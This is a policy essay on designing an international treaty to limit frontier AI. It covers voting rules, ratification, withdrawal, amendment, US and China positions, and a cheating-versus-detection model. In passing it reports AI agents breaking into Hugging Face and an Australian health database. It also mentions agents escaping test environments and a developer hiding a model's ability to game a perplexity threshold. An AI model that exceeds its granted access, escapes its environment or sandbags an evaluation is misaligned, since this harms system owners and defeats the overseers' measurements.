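In 2022 Steven Hoffman, a Canadian scholar of health law, and his colleagues published the largest review of the evidence on whether treaties work. In Nautilus' *Do international treaties work?*, they describe searching about 24,000 records and finding 224 relevant studies, 82 of which gave enough detail to combine statistically. They found that treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except in trade and finance. In other fields, including security, enforcement mechanisms were the only design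 choice that seemed able to improve results. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, recommend that policymakers use more of them.

That supports Downs and his colleagues, but Hoffman's team also found that the treaties that worked seemed to do so by changing norms and expectations, more than through slower legal processes, which is closer to the Chayeses' view. Trade may be an exception because trade rules are easy to enforce. A country that breaks one can soon face tariffs from its partners, but a country can't punish another for running a secret laboratory by opening its own.

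The finding on enforcement is weaker than it sounds. States choose which treaties to join, and those willing to accept penalties may already have intended to comply. Researchers also cannot observe how many countries would have built nuclear weapons without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. An average over many fields is a poor guide to how one treaty with careful inspections would perform, and it hides successes such as the Montreal Protocol on ozone. The finding is still a good reason not to assume that an AI treaty would work just because states had signed it.

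### Where AI differs

Like nuclear technology, AI depends on scarce materials that inspectors can count, in this case chips. The Baruch Plan's problem with the order of steps would also return, because the country ahead in AI would want to inspect its rival's data centres before slowing down.

The differences between AI and the weapons covered by earlier treaties mostly make an agreement harder. Governments owned the nuclear weapons they agreed to limit, whereas private companies build frontier AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows that governments can regulate an industry with its help. But chemical companies earned little or nothing from nerve gas, while AI companies would be accepting limits on their main product.

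*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025), a talk on an earlier version of the Institute's draft, compares the $10 billion market for ozone-destroying chemicals in the 1980s with the $4 trillion stock-market value of the chipmaker Nvidia. A company's value is not the same as a market's size, but the gap would be large on any measure. Inspecting data centres would also be more sensitive than inspecting reactors, because a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and armies at once, and its records could reveal much more.

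Zaidi and Dafoe point to another difference between nuclear weapons and AI. Once a country can be sure of striking back after a nuclear attack, more warheads add little, so the superpowers could give some up without losing much. AI has no obvious point at which a bigger lead stops being useful.

Technical change can also make a limit ineffective. The 1972 agreement capped missile launchers but not warheads, so both sides fitted several warheads to each missile and their arsenals grew. That took years, but a limit on training compute could become outdated before an AI treaty took effect.

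The nuclear treaties also relied on destroyed missiles being gone for good. A trained model is a file, and a government that deletes it in front of inspectors may have a copy elsewhere. Biological weapons pose the most similar problem, because a state can keep a vial of a pathogen in a freezer and grow more later, and states have never agreed on inspections for them. Chips cannot be copied like files, so inspectors can limit the training of new models much more reliably than they can remove one that already exists.

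Scher sees one difference between superintelligence and nuclear weapons that would make agreement easier. A state that gives up nuclear weapons loses an advantage over its enemies, but it would lose nothing by giving up a superintelligence that nobody could control, because that superintelligence would kill its makers too. This would make agreement easier only if governments believed the danger was real. In 1946, many American officials still thought of the bomb as the weapon that would let them win, even though the world had seen what happened to Hiroshima.

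## Writing the rules on votes, amendment and withdrawal

Acheson and Lippmann were probably right that no voting rule can settle what great powers do in a crisis. But the body running an AI charter would also make many smaller decisions, such as where to set a threshold or whether a safety test should cover political answers. In those cases, the voting rule would often decide whose view prevailed. The drafters may also get a value wrong, and the rules on amendment and withdrawal determine whether later governments can correct it and what a state can do if the others refuse.

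### How the great powers got their veto

Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin agreed the voting rule for the UN Security Council at Yalta in February 1945, two months before fifty states met in San Francisco to write the UN Charter. The rule gave each of the five permanent members a veto over any decision that was not about procedure. Herbert Evatt, Australia's foreign minister, led the smaller states that objected. He wanted to keep the veto for the use of force but remove it from the Council's efforts to settle disputes peacefully.

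Tom Connally, a senator on the US delegation, told the smaller states that they could go home and say they had defeated the veto, but they would also have to say they had torn up the Charter. He ripped up his copy of the draft in front of them. Evatt's amendment failed by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions. Many of those who abstained probably disliked the veto but believed the threat.

The smaller states did get some of what they wanted. A permanent member cannot veto a discussion. The Soviet delegation had demanded that power until Stalin gave way in June. The General Assembly, where each state has one vote, gained the right to discuss almost anything within the Charter's scope. Latin American governments won an article recognising that states may defend themselves and one another until the Council acts.

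The great powers also agreed that the Assembly would consider a conference to review the Charter after ten years. In 1955 the Assembly decided to hold one at "an appropriate time", but has still not done so. Any change would have needed ratification by all five permanent members. If smaller states accept an American and Chinese veto in an AI charter, they should ask for benefits that start at once, such as access to incident reports, because a promise to reconsider the veto later is worth little when its holders can block the change.

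### Counting states, people or computers

One state, one vote treats governments as legal equals, but states differ enormously in population. A two-thirds majority of the UN's 193 members is 129 states. By the UN's population estimates for 2025, the 129 smallest, from Tuvalu (about 10,000 people) to Chile (20 million), have about 720 million people in total, just under 9 per cent of humanity. In theory they could pass a decision opposed by the governments of the other 91 per cent. The 65 smallest, with under 1 per cent of humanity, could block one. These states are unlikely to vote together, since the 129 include Israel, Cuba, Switzerland and Somalia, but the possibility explains why large countries distrust the rule.

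If votes followed population, the largest 17 or so states would hold two-thirds of them and could outvote the other 176. China and India together would have about 35 per cent, enough to block any decision that needed a two-thirds majority, while the United States would have 4 per cent. Weighting votes this way also treats each government as speaking for its people, yet China's government would cast over 1.4 billion people's votes without ever having faced them in a competitive election.

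The International Monetary Fund weights votes mainly by the size of each member's economy. The United States has about 16.5 per cent of the votes, and the most important decisions need 85 per cent, so it can block them on its own. In 2010 the Fund's members agreed to give China, India and Brazil a larger share, but the change took effect only in 2016 because the US Congress delayed approving it. Voting weights reflect the balance of power when members set them, and members who would lose from a revision can delay it.

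The parties to the Montreal Protocol on ozone changed their voting rule more quickly. Under the original text, two-thirds of the parties voting could tighten the limits on a listed chemical if they accounted for at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat. Rich countries used most of those chemicals, so they could block any decision. In the London Amendment of 1990, the parties replaced the consumption test with a double majority. The two-thirds must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others.

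Under the protocol's *Article 2*, the result of such a vote binds every party, including those that voted against, normally six months after the official notice of the decision. This is consistent with the principle of consent because each state accepted the procedure when it ratified. The procedure applies only to chemicals already on the list, and adding a new one requires an amendment that states ratify separately. In practice the parties have made these decisions by consensus, but a government negotiates differently when it knows that the others could eventually outvote it.

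The next table applies each rule to an AI charter with 193 parties, all voting. It uses the UN scientific panel's figures for shares of computing power, about 75 per cent for the United States and 15 per cent for China.

| Rule | Who could pass a decision | What the United States and China could block |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of states | Any 129 states, even those with 9 per cent of humanity | Nothing, unless 63 other states joined them |
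| Two-thirds of votes, weighted by population | The 17 or so largest states | Nothing by themselves, with about 21 per cent; China could block with India |
| Two-thirds of states, with half the world's AI computing power | Any 129 states that include the United States | The United States could block everything alone; China could not |
| Two-thirds of states, with a majority of "frontier states" and of the others | A coalition from both groups | Everything, if there are four or fewer frontier states |
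| The Security Council's rule | Nine of 15 members, if no permanent member votes against | Either could block everything alone |

China would have no reason to accept the computing rule, which would give the United States a veto but not China. The effect of the double majority depends on which countries count as frontier states. If only the United States and China did, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto. In a group of ten, the two together would need three allies to block a decision. If a measurable threshold determines membership, rather than a fixed list, each country's veto would therefore disappear without an amendment as more countries build large data centres.

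The double majority seems the best of these rules for questions of value, such as what a safety test should cover, because neither rich nor poor countries could impose an answer on the other group. The two main powers would probably insist on a veto over the limits themselves. Drafters could confine the veto to decisions about those limits, as Evatt tried to do in 1945.

### When the treaty starts

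The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty prohibits every nuclear explosion. The General Assembly adopted it in September 1996, but it will not enter into force until 44 named states have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, these states had nuclear power or research reactors and were members of the Conference on Disarmament, where governments negotiated the text. Britain, China and Russia insisted on the list because they did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel remained free to start. India objected to others making its ratification a condition without its agreement, and it has never signed.

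Thirty years later the treaty has 179 ratifications and is still not in force. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) names the nine states that still need to ratify it. The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel have signed but not ratified; India, Pakistan and North Korea have done neither; and Russia revoked its ratification in 2023. Any one of them can keep the treaty from binding the other 43 states on the list.

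The test-ban treaty has had some effect even though it is not yet in force. Countries have carried out over 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945 but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, and an international network of stations already monitors for explosions. However, inspectors cannot visit a suspected test site until the treaty is in force. In late 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which both deny, and nobody has the authority to inspect the sites.

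A low ratification threshold lets a treaty take effect sooner. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only fifty ratifications and took effect in January 2021, but no state that has such weapons has joined it. An AI charter that started this way could set up an incident-reporting system and give its members common terms for buying AI systems. It would not limit frontier training, because the states that host nearly all of it would be outside. A fixed starting date can put pressure on those states, as it did on the US Senate over the Chemical Weapons Convention. But American chemical companies stood to lose trade if the US stayed out of that convention, and AI companies would have less to lose from a treaty among their smaller customers.

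Some drafters require the ratifying states to account for a set share of the regulated activity, instead of requiring particular states to ratify. The Montreal Protocol needed eleven ratifications from parties that accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals. Kyoto needed ratification by parties that accounted for 55 per cent of the industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. After the United States refused to join, the others could not reach 55 per cent without Russia, which used this leverage to win European support for its entry into the World Trade Organization. In AI, any requirement above 25 per cent of computing power could not be met without the United States, which would give it the same leverage.

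Latin American governments got around this problem in their 1967 treaty for a nuclear-weapon-free region. The treaty was to take effect once every state in the region had ratified it, but each state could waive this condition for itself. The willing states were soon bound, although Cuba did not ratify until 2002. Drafters of an AI charter could copy the waiver or set two starting points. The institutions and the duty to report incidents could begin after thirty ratifications, and the limits on training only once the United States and China had both joined. The first states to ratify would then gain something while they waited, and neither power would have to accept the limits before the other did.

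### Leaving

The drafters in San Francisco left a right of withdrawal out of the UN Charter, partly because of what had happened to the League of Nations. President Wilson had obtained a right to leave the League with two years' notice, and Japan and Germany used it in 1933. Even so, the delegates recorded that the UN would not force a member to stay if an amendment changed its duties against its will. Indonesia left in January 1965 and came back the next year.

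Most treaties have an exit clause. *Exiting Treaties* (Helfer, 2005), by the American law professor Laurence Helfer, was the first large count of how often states use one. Between 1945 and 2004, governments ratified multilateral treaties 32,021 times and left them 1,547 times, about one exit for every 21 ratifications. These exits were concentrated in a few treaties. States had left only 191 (3.5 per cent) of the 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945. Many exits are routine, for instance when a government replaces an old labour convention with a newer one. *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, a later study of over 4,800 withdrawals between 1919 and 2019, found that states leave security agreements less often than economic or environmental ones.

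Helfer explains why drafters find the withdrawal clause difficult. Before a treaty exists, an easy exit makes governments more willing to sign, because those unsure about the future know they can leave. They may also accept stricter duties than they otherwise would. Peacock and colleagues (2020), in *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, cite research showing that the countries about to join the EU in 2004 campaigned for a right to leave, as protection against later policies they might dislike. Britain supported them, and in 2017 became the first member to use that right.

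Once the treaty is in force, the same clause weakens trust. A government will hesitate to close a chip factory or give up its lead if its rival can leave next year. One departure can also set off others. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would leave the landmine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. But a treaty that is hard to leave may encourage secret cheating. Helfer points out that a state that withdraws openly at least warns the others.

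Lennart Finke's 2026 paper applies these questions to a limit on the computing used to train AI. It separates two reasons for ending a limit. The agreement may have achieved its purpose, or one party may want to leave even though it hasn't. Finke also distinguishes a "relaxation condition", which allows a higher limit, from a "termination condition", which ends the agreement. He reviewed agreements on nuclear arms, warships, missile defence, biological weapons, climate and ozone. None specified conditions for ending the whole treaty because it had succeeded, and most only set out how a dissatisfied party could leave.

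Finke would want such a condition to track the real level of risk, leave states enough sovereignty, be easy to verify and have a precedent, in that order of priority. No candidate does well on all four. A fixed date is easy to verify but says nothing about whether AI has become safer. A year without serious incidents is also fairly easy to check, but someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause an incident. A quiet year under the limit also would not prove that development without it was safe. Progress in safety research is the most accurate measure of risk, though experts do not agree on how much would be enough.

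Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the limit. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. A party could leave because of extraordinary events by giving four months' notice.

The fastest large AI data centre so far took four months to build. Finke imagines a country outside the agreement that has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the agreement's limit and starts building a data centre. Members would need to be free to respond before it was finished, which limits the notice period for withdrawal to about four months. That is shorter than the notice period in about 70 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites.

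A notice period that suits a missile treaty may be too long for an AI treaty. Finke uses an estimate that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the United States had to wait twelve months before responding to a rival outside the treaty, it could lose its whole lead, and its government might start training in secret. Training methods would also improve during the wait. At the rate Scher and colleagues assume, the computing needed to train a given model would fall by about 30 per cent in four months.

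However, four months' notice may be too short for the states that remain. A country that leaves keeps the chips it was using to run existing models, and a large data centre could exceed the Institute's threshold for banned training within hours of the notice period ending. Inspectors should at least keep full access until the last day.

The draft on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is much stricter. Under Article XV, a party may leave with twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. During that year, it must help inspectors certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI after it leaves. This protects everyone else, but giving notice would not help a government that wanted to leave so that it could lawfully train such a system.

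Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if every country that could develop frontier AI had joined. He bases this partly on the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships and had no early exit. It is a mixed precedent. Japan gave notice in December 1934, the treaty ended for every party two years later, and the main naval powers went back to building. (Finke dates the notice to the end of a 24-year period, but the treaty was not yet thirteen years old.)

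### Changing the text later

In September 1789 Thomas Jefferson wrote to James Madison that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that each generation may use it but not bind the next. He calculated from life expectancy tables that most of the adults alive at any time would be dead in about nineteen years, and concluded that every constitution and law should expire after that long. Madison replied that the living owe something to the dead for the improvements they inherit, and that a government that regularly lapsed would leave dangerous gaps. Drafters of an AI charter face the same disagreement, and would also have to consider that its first authors may come mostly from a few cultures.

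A clause that nobody may amend gives a value the strongest protection, but it is also the most dangerous kind if the drafters are wrong. The US constitution of 1787, for example, barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. Fixed clauses are safer when they protect people's ability to object later, as the ban on punishing criticism in the charter's name does. That ban also expresses a value, but it leaves the next generation more choices than a fixed definition of "human flourishing" would.

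Governments can also make a rule harder to change for a limited time. Their 1991 agreement on the Antarctic environment bans mining, and until 2048 the states that run the treaty system can change the ban only by unanimous agreement. After that, any of them can request a review conference, where a majority can adopt a change, though ratifying it would still be difficult.

A scheduled review may not change a charter, because the old text stays in force unless enough states agree on a new one. Governments have amended the UN Charter only to enlarge two of its councils and adjust the related voting rules. The draft on the book's website provides for a review conference after three years, but under Article XIV a single party can stop an amendment to the main text. A change recommended by the executive council takes effect unless a state rejects it within 90 days. A foreign ministry with two people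 working on AI could miss that deadline and be counted as consenting.

With an expiry date, the text lapses unless those who want to keep it win the argument again. This gives weaker states bargaining power, provided they use it. The voting rule for renewal then matters as much as the date. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty allowed a majority of its parties to decide on an extension in 1995. Finke's version would need all the parties to agree, so a single government that wanted to resume the race might be able to block renewal by refusing. If agreement seems too unlikely, he suggests letting a chosen subset of the parties decide, which would again raise the question of who chooses the subset.

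The value clauses could expire after perhaps fifteen years, when many of the governments renewing them would have had no part in writing the first version. Little harm would follow if a definition of "fair" lapsed for six months while delegates argued. But if a limit on training lapsed, a developer could use the gap to build a system that a later agreement could not undo, so a limit could stay in force until the parties replace it. A double majority could be able to raise the limit, so that two governments could not keep it in place for decades against everyone else's wishes.

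## Whether today's AI powers would accept binding limits

The charter's rules on voting and withdrawal will matter little unless the United States and China join, because the two countries have about 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers. In autumn 2026 both governments said that AI must stay under human control, but neither has publicly offered to let anyone else check whether it does.

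### What governments have said

Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, said at the New Delhi summit in February 2026 that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. On 23 September he told the UN Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to News' *US totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence* (2026). He thought Americans' elected representatives should regulate AI for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance* quotes him saying that the American government's first duty was to make AI benefit its citizens and "safeguard their liberty and way of life".

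Six days later, President Trump and six executives, from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that dismissed its auditor for finding too many problems would risk bad publicity and the president's anger, and foreign governments would have no say.

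China says it wants UN rules. Fu Cong, its ambassador, told the same Council meeting in September that governments should soon agree on a global framework with broad support. He also said that every country had the right to choose its own AI products, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports that on 24 November he criticised governments that stretch the idea of national security and put up "technological barriers". He presumably meant American limits on chip exports.

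China has not had to give anything up so far to support UN rules. As long as the United States is certain to refuse a global treaty, Chinese diplomats can call for one without having to say how many inspectors China would admit.

European governments have gone furthest in binding themselves. Under the EU's AI Act, developers that sell the largest models in Europe must already assess the risks those models pose and report serious incidents. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Council that governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026).

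India has put access first. In its AI guidelines of November 2025, the government decided against a new AI law for now, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi included national sovereignty among the five principles he presented at the New Delhi summit. India would probably object to any AI treaty that divided states into two classes, even one with mild duties, on the same grounds as it objects to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

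Singapore has suggested a framework convention and Barbados's prime minister wants a kill switch, but both countries have less to lose from limits on frontier training than the AI powers do. Many other governments are worried. AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's September debate, up from five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). But as Nighat Dad, a digital-rights lawyer who has advised the UN, told Stokel-Walker in *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (2026), "the brakes sit with a handful of AI companies" and the governments that host them.

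### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

In late September, after Xi's visit to the White House, the United States and China announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The key sentences of the two official texts, reprinted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost identical, except that the Americans call it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese call it the "AI Dialogue". The White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the American term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

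On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Six days later, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

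Bessent described the result on television the next day. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different rules, because a ship's defence system that shoots down a missile without waiting for an officer would break the first but probably not the second.

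VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement after the talks mentioned the agreement. Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on AI but did not say what they would be or when officials would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Realitatea's *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi* reported that when an interviewer asked him about the guardrails, he said he and Xi had not gone into definitions. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites Xinhua's report that Xi wanted the two countries to "ensure that AI remains under human control".

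A spoken promise between governments can be legally binding. In 1933, the Permanent Court of International Justice held Norway to an assurance about Greenland that its foreign minister had given a Danish diplomat in conversation. The judges knew what he had said because he had written it down. Nobody could hold Trump or Xi to guardrails in the same way, because neither has defined them.

Even so, Trump's position has shifted from reluctance to add any guardrails in September to wanting "moderate regulations for safety purposes" by November, according to Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*. He said he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He still opposes what he calls globalist regulation, so he seems willing to consider, at most, a deal between the United States and China. He and Xi may discuss one in December,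 when both are expected at the G20 summit in Miami.

### What the companies ask for

In September Dario Amodei called on developers to slow down until safety work and independent oversight caught up. Stokel-Walker reported that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea but did not help work out the details. In the same article, Tony Oweke, a former adviser to Kenya's UN mission, complained that the companies kept asking governments to act together but had "failed to show up in any meaningful ways" when the UN discussed AI. Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council two days after the article appeared, which takes much less work than negotiating.

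OpenAI made the most specific company proposal on 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*. It wants limits on how far AI surpasses people, though these limits could rise as safety methods improve. Developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. At the first, they would have to show that people could still monitor what a model was doing.

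OpenAI would set the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of eight means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower scores mean better predictions, and an inspector can calculate them quickly. However, two developers' scores are comparable only if they use the same text and count words in the same way, and a developer could deliberately worsen its score by hiding some of its model's ability. The choice of text would also matter, because a model that predicts English well may predict Swahili badly.

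OpenAI said its pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost", since it could not know whether other companies were being as careful. That gives a company good reason to want rules that also bind its rivals. In the United States, companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might also break competition law, whereas a government could require them all to do so. But OpenAI asks for shared "standards" and a commitment from every frontier developer, without mentioning a treaty or saying who would stop a company that crossed a threshold too early.

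### When a state would keep its promise

Suppose two rivals have agreed to limit training, and one of them is considering a secret run above the limit. Let B be what it gains if both keep the agreement, T what it gains by cheating undetected, P what it is left with if it is caught, and p the chance of being caught. Keeping the agreement is the better choice when:

B ≥ (1 − p)T + pP

The right-hand side is the average result of cheating. If T > B > P, then p must be at least (T − B) ÷ (T − P).

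If a state gets B = 3 from complying, T = 5 from cheating undetected and P = 1 from cheating and being caught, the chance of detection has to reach 0.5 before cheating is no better than complying. At that point, both bring an average of 3. If a secret lead in AI raises T to 50, the required chance rises to 47 ÷ 49, or about 0.96, so inspectors would have to catch nearly every violation. With a penalty severe enough that a state loses 50 when caught (P = −50), the required chance falls to 47 ÷ 100, or 0.47.

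It is hard to think of a penalty that severe for the United States or China. Other states could cut a small country off from chips, but the United States and China can each veto any UN sanctions against themselves. A drafter has to rely mostly on detection for these two.

A government's beliefs about the danger change the result even more. Suppose the secretly trained system could escape control, in which case its makers would lose 1,000. If a government puts the chance of this at 1 per cent, T falls from 50 to 0.99 × 50 − 0.01 × 1,000, or 39.5, and inspectors still have to catch 95 per cent of violations. If it puts the chance at 5 per cent, T falls to −2.5, and a rational government would not cheat even without inspections.

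| Case | T | P | Chance of detection needed (B = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small gain from cheating | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Large gain | 50 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Large gain, severe penalty | 50 | −50 | 0.47 |
| Large gain, 1% risk of disaster | 39.5 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Large gain, 5% risk of disaster | −2.5 | 1 | None |

The numbers are invented, and the model omits several things a negotiator would worry about, including inspectors' errors. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest state 5 per cent of the time and the penalty is −50, the expected payoff from honesty is only 0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 50, or 0.35. At 6 per cent it is negative. Severe penalties therefore deter cheats but also discourage honest states from joining.

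The model also treats a government as one person with fixed preferences. Trump's commerce secretary has favoured selling chips to China, while Bessent has been more hawkish, and a later president might reverse either policy. A company could also gain from a secret training run while its government bore the penalty.

Governments may also disagree about p, the chance that cheating is detected. A government tempted to cheat is deterred by its own estimate of p, while its rival will sign only if its own estimate is high. If Chinese officials thought the inspectors worked for American intelligence, better inspection would make them less willing to let inspectors in.

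### Rivalry and a decisive lead

Trump said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins", and Bessent said of the race that "we must stay ahead", according to Frudd. If both men mean this literally, T is enormous and no likely inspection system would be good enough. The timing of the November chip restrictions supports that reading.

Rival powers have agreed to limit weapons before. After the Cuban missile crisis, the American and Soviet governments tried to ban all nuclear tests but could not agree on inspections. The Americans wanted seven a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. So in August 1963 they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory, and continued testing underground. The closest equivalent for AI would be a limit on the largest data centres, which satellites can find, although they cannot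 detect what the chips are computing.

Secrecy is an obstacle, but governments have found ways around it. The United States accepts international inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, though its implementing law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that governments can limit frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Baker and colleagues found that the hardware for verifying such limits without on-site inspectors still needs years of work.

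The belief in a decisive lead is probably the largest obstacle, and the evidence for it is thin. A lead is decisive only if the leader can use it to stop others from catching up. OpenAI was clearly ahead when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, but competitors roughly matched it within about a year. The estimate Finke used put American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. But even a short lead might grow quickly if AI systems take over most AI research. A government can also refuse a treaty without good evidence. General Groves's view of how long the American atomic monopoly would last influenced policy even though it was wrong.

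### Shared danger, scarce chips and recent incidents

Optimists can point out that both presidents now describe AI as dangerous. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people controlling a system a thousand times smarter than they were, according to VOA. Trump said on 20 November that AI "may be too super", but he has also called it "almost completely good". In the model's terms, he does not seem to see a 5 per cent chance of disaster.

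Andrea Miotti, who drafted the 2023 treaty on a compute cap, wrote in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act without waiting for another warning shot. In *Statement* (2026), Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI, welcomed the September speeches but said the situation needed practical solutions.

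Few companies make advanced chips, so inspectors could find out where most of them are. But the American government is using the same bottleneck to hold China back. A Chinese official who agreed to register every chip might reasonably expect Washington to use the register to plan its next export controls. China has also ordered few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy, while it tries to build its own. The more chips China makes itself, the less inspectors can learn from foreign sales records, so counting chips will probably get harder with each year of delay.

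The recent incidents are the best evidence that the AI powers could consent to binding limits. The two governments agreed their incident channel about two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. KJZZ noted that Trump announced the joint guardrails while under pressure over technology outages at home. International lawyers also see an opportunity, and Koh and Walton (2026) argue in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call* that the companies' warnings demand urgent legal work.

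The international response to the Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 suggests how far today's AI powers might go in accepting binding limits. That September, states adopted a treaty requiring them to notify one another of nuclear accidents that might affect other countries. The United States and the Soviet Union both signed on the first day, and the treaty was in force by the end of October. It did not require states to report accidents with nuclear weapons, or limit the kinds of reactor they could build. A binding duty to report AI incidents therefore seems well within reach, and the US–China channel could become the start of one. Limits on training would be a much bigger concession, and no incident so far appears to have frightened either government enough to accept them.

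### Whether a treaty takes away sovereignty

Kratsios objects to global governance partly on grounds of sovereignty. The standard legal reply comes from the case of the *Wimbledon*, a British steamship chartered by a French company. In March 1921 Germany stopped the ship from carrying munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. Germany said it was neutral in Poland's war with Soviet Russia, but the Treaty of Versailles required it to keep the canal open to the ships of every nation at peace with Germany.

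In the *Wimbledon* case of 1923, the Permanent Court of International Justice ruled against Germany. The judges accepted that a treaty restricts how a state uses its sovereign rights, but held that "the right of entering into international engagements is an attribute of State sovereignty". A state that could not bind itself would have less power, because nobody could rely on its promises. The case is still an awkward basis for a theory of consent, since Germany had signed the treaty under threat of invasion.

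The ruling answers the claim that any binding limit violates sovereignty. If two-thirds of the US Senate approved a cap on training, Americans' own representatives would have made that decision, as Kratsios says they should. The ruling is a weaker answer to worries about what happens after ratification, because a state that joins a body with wide powers agrees to decisions nobody has yet made and may later be outvoted. That concern is reasonable, and drafters can reduce it by stating the limits in the text and giving the body little power to extend them.

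Fu Cong also appeals to sovereignty, but he uses it to criticise states that withhold technology or interfere in others' affairs. Neither he nor Kratsios offers much to a country like Australia, whose government found that an American company's AI agent had entered a health statistics database. Australia lost some control over its own systems without signing a treaty, and a treaty might have given it a right to be told about the agent's access.

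### Cultural objections and national interests

Countries' positions seem to follow national interest more than culture. Canada and the United Kingdom share a language, a legal tradition and much of their political thought with the United States, yet both signed the Paris Declaration and the United States did not. The more relevant difference is that most frontier developers are American. This comparison is rough, because France hosts Mistral AI and also signed.

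Governments' positions have also changed faster than cultures do. An American president signed the Council of Europe convention in 2024, and less than two years later his successor's adviser rejected global governance. Trump himself moved towards guardrails in about eight weeks. A government's stated principles should apply even when they are inconvenient. The United States says each country should govern its own AI, yet its November rules cover chips in other countries' data centres. China defends every state's right to choose its technology, but its own rules restrict which chatbots its citizens may use.

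A negotiator can test whether an objection is cultural by removing the words a government dislikes and keeping the duty. If it is, the government should be more willing to sign. If the government finds a new reason to refuse, its first reason was probably a pretext for protecting an interest. The Call for Control was close to such a test, since it named few contested values and neither power signed. The result is inconclusive because the Call also proposed an international institution, which the United States opposes in any wording. The reverse test is to keep the words and offer something in return, such as computing power or a seat on the council. A government that then drops its objection was probably bargaining, but one that still refuses may sincerely object.

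Culture is likely to matter more once the two powers have decided they want an agreement. Their different names for the dialogue did no harm because nothing depended on them, but the incident channel will need an agreed definition of "incident". Both governments would presumably include an agent that escapes from its test environment. Chinese officials might also want to report an American chatbot that helped people in Shanghai organise a protest, which American officials would not accept as a safety failure.
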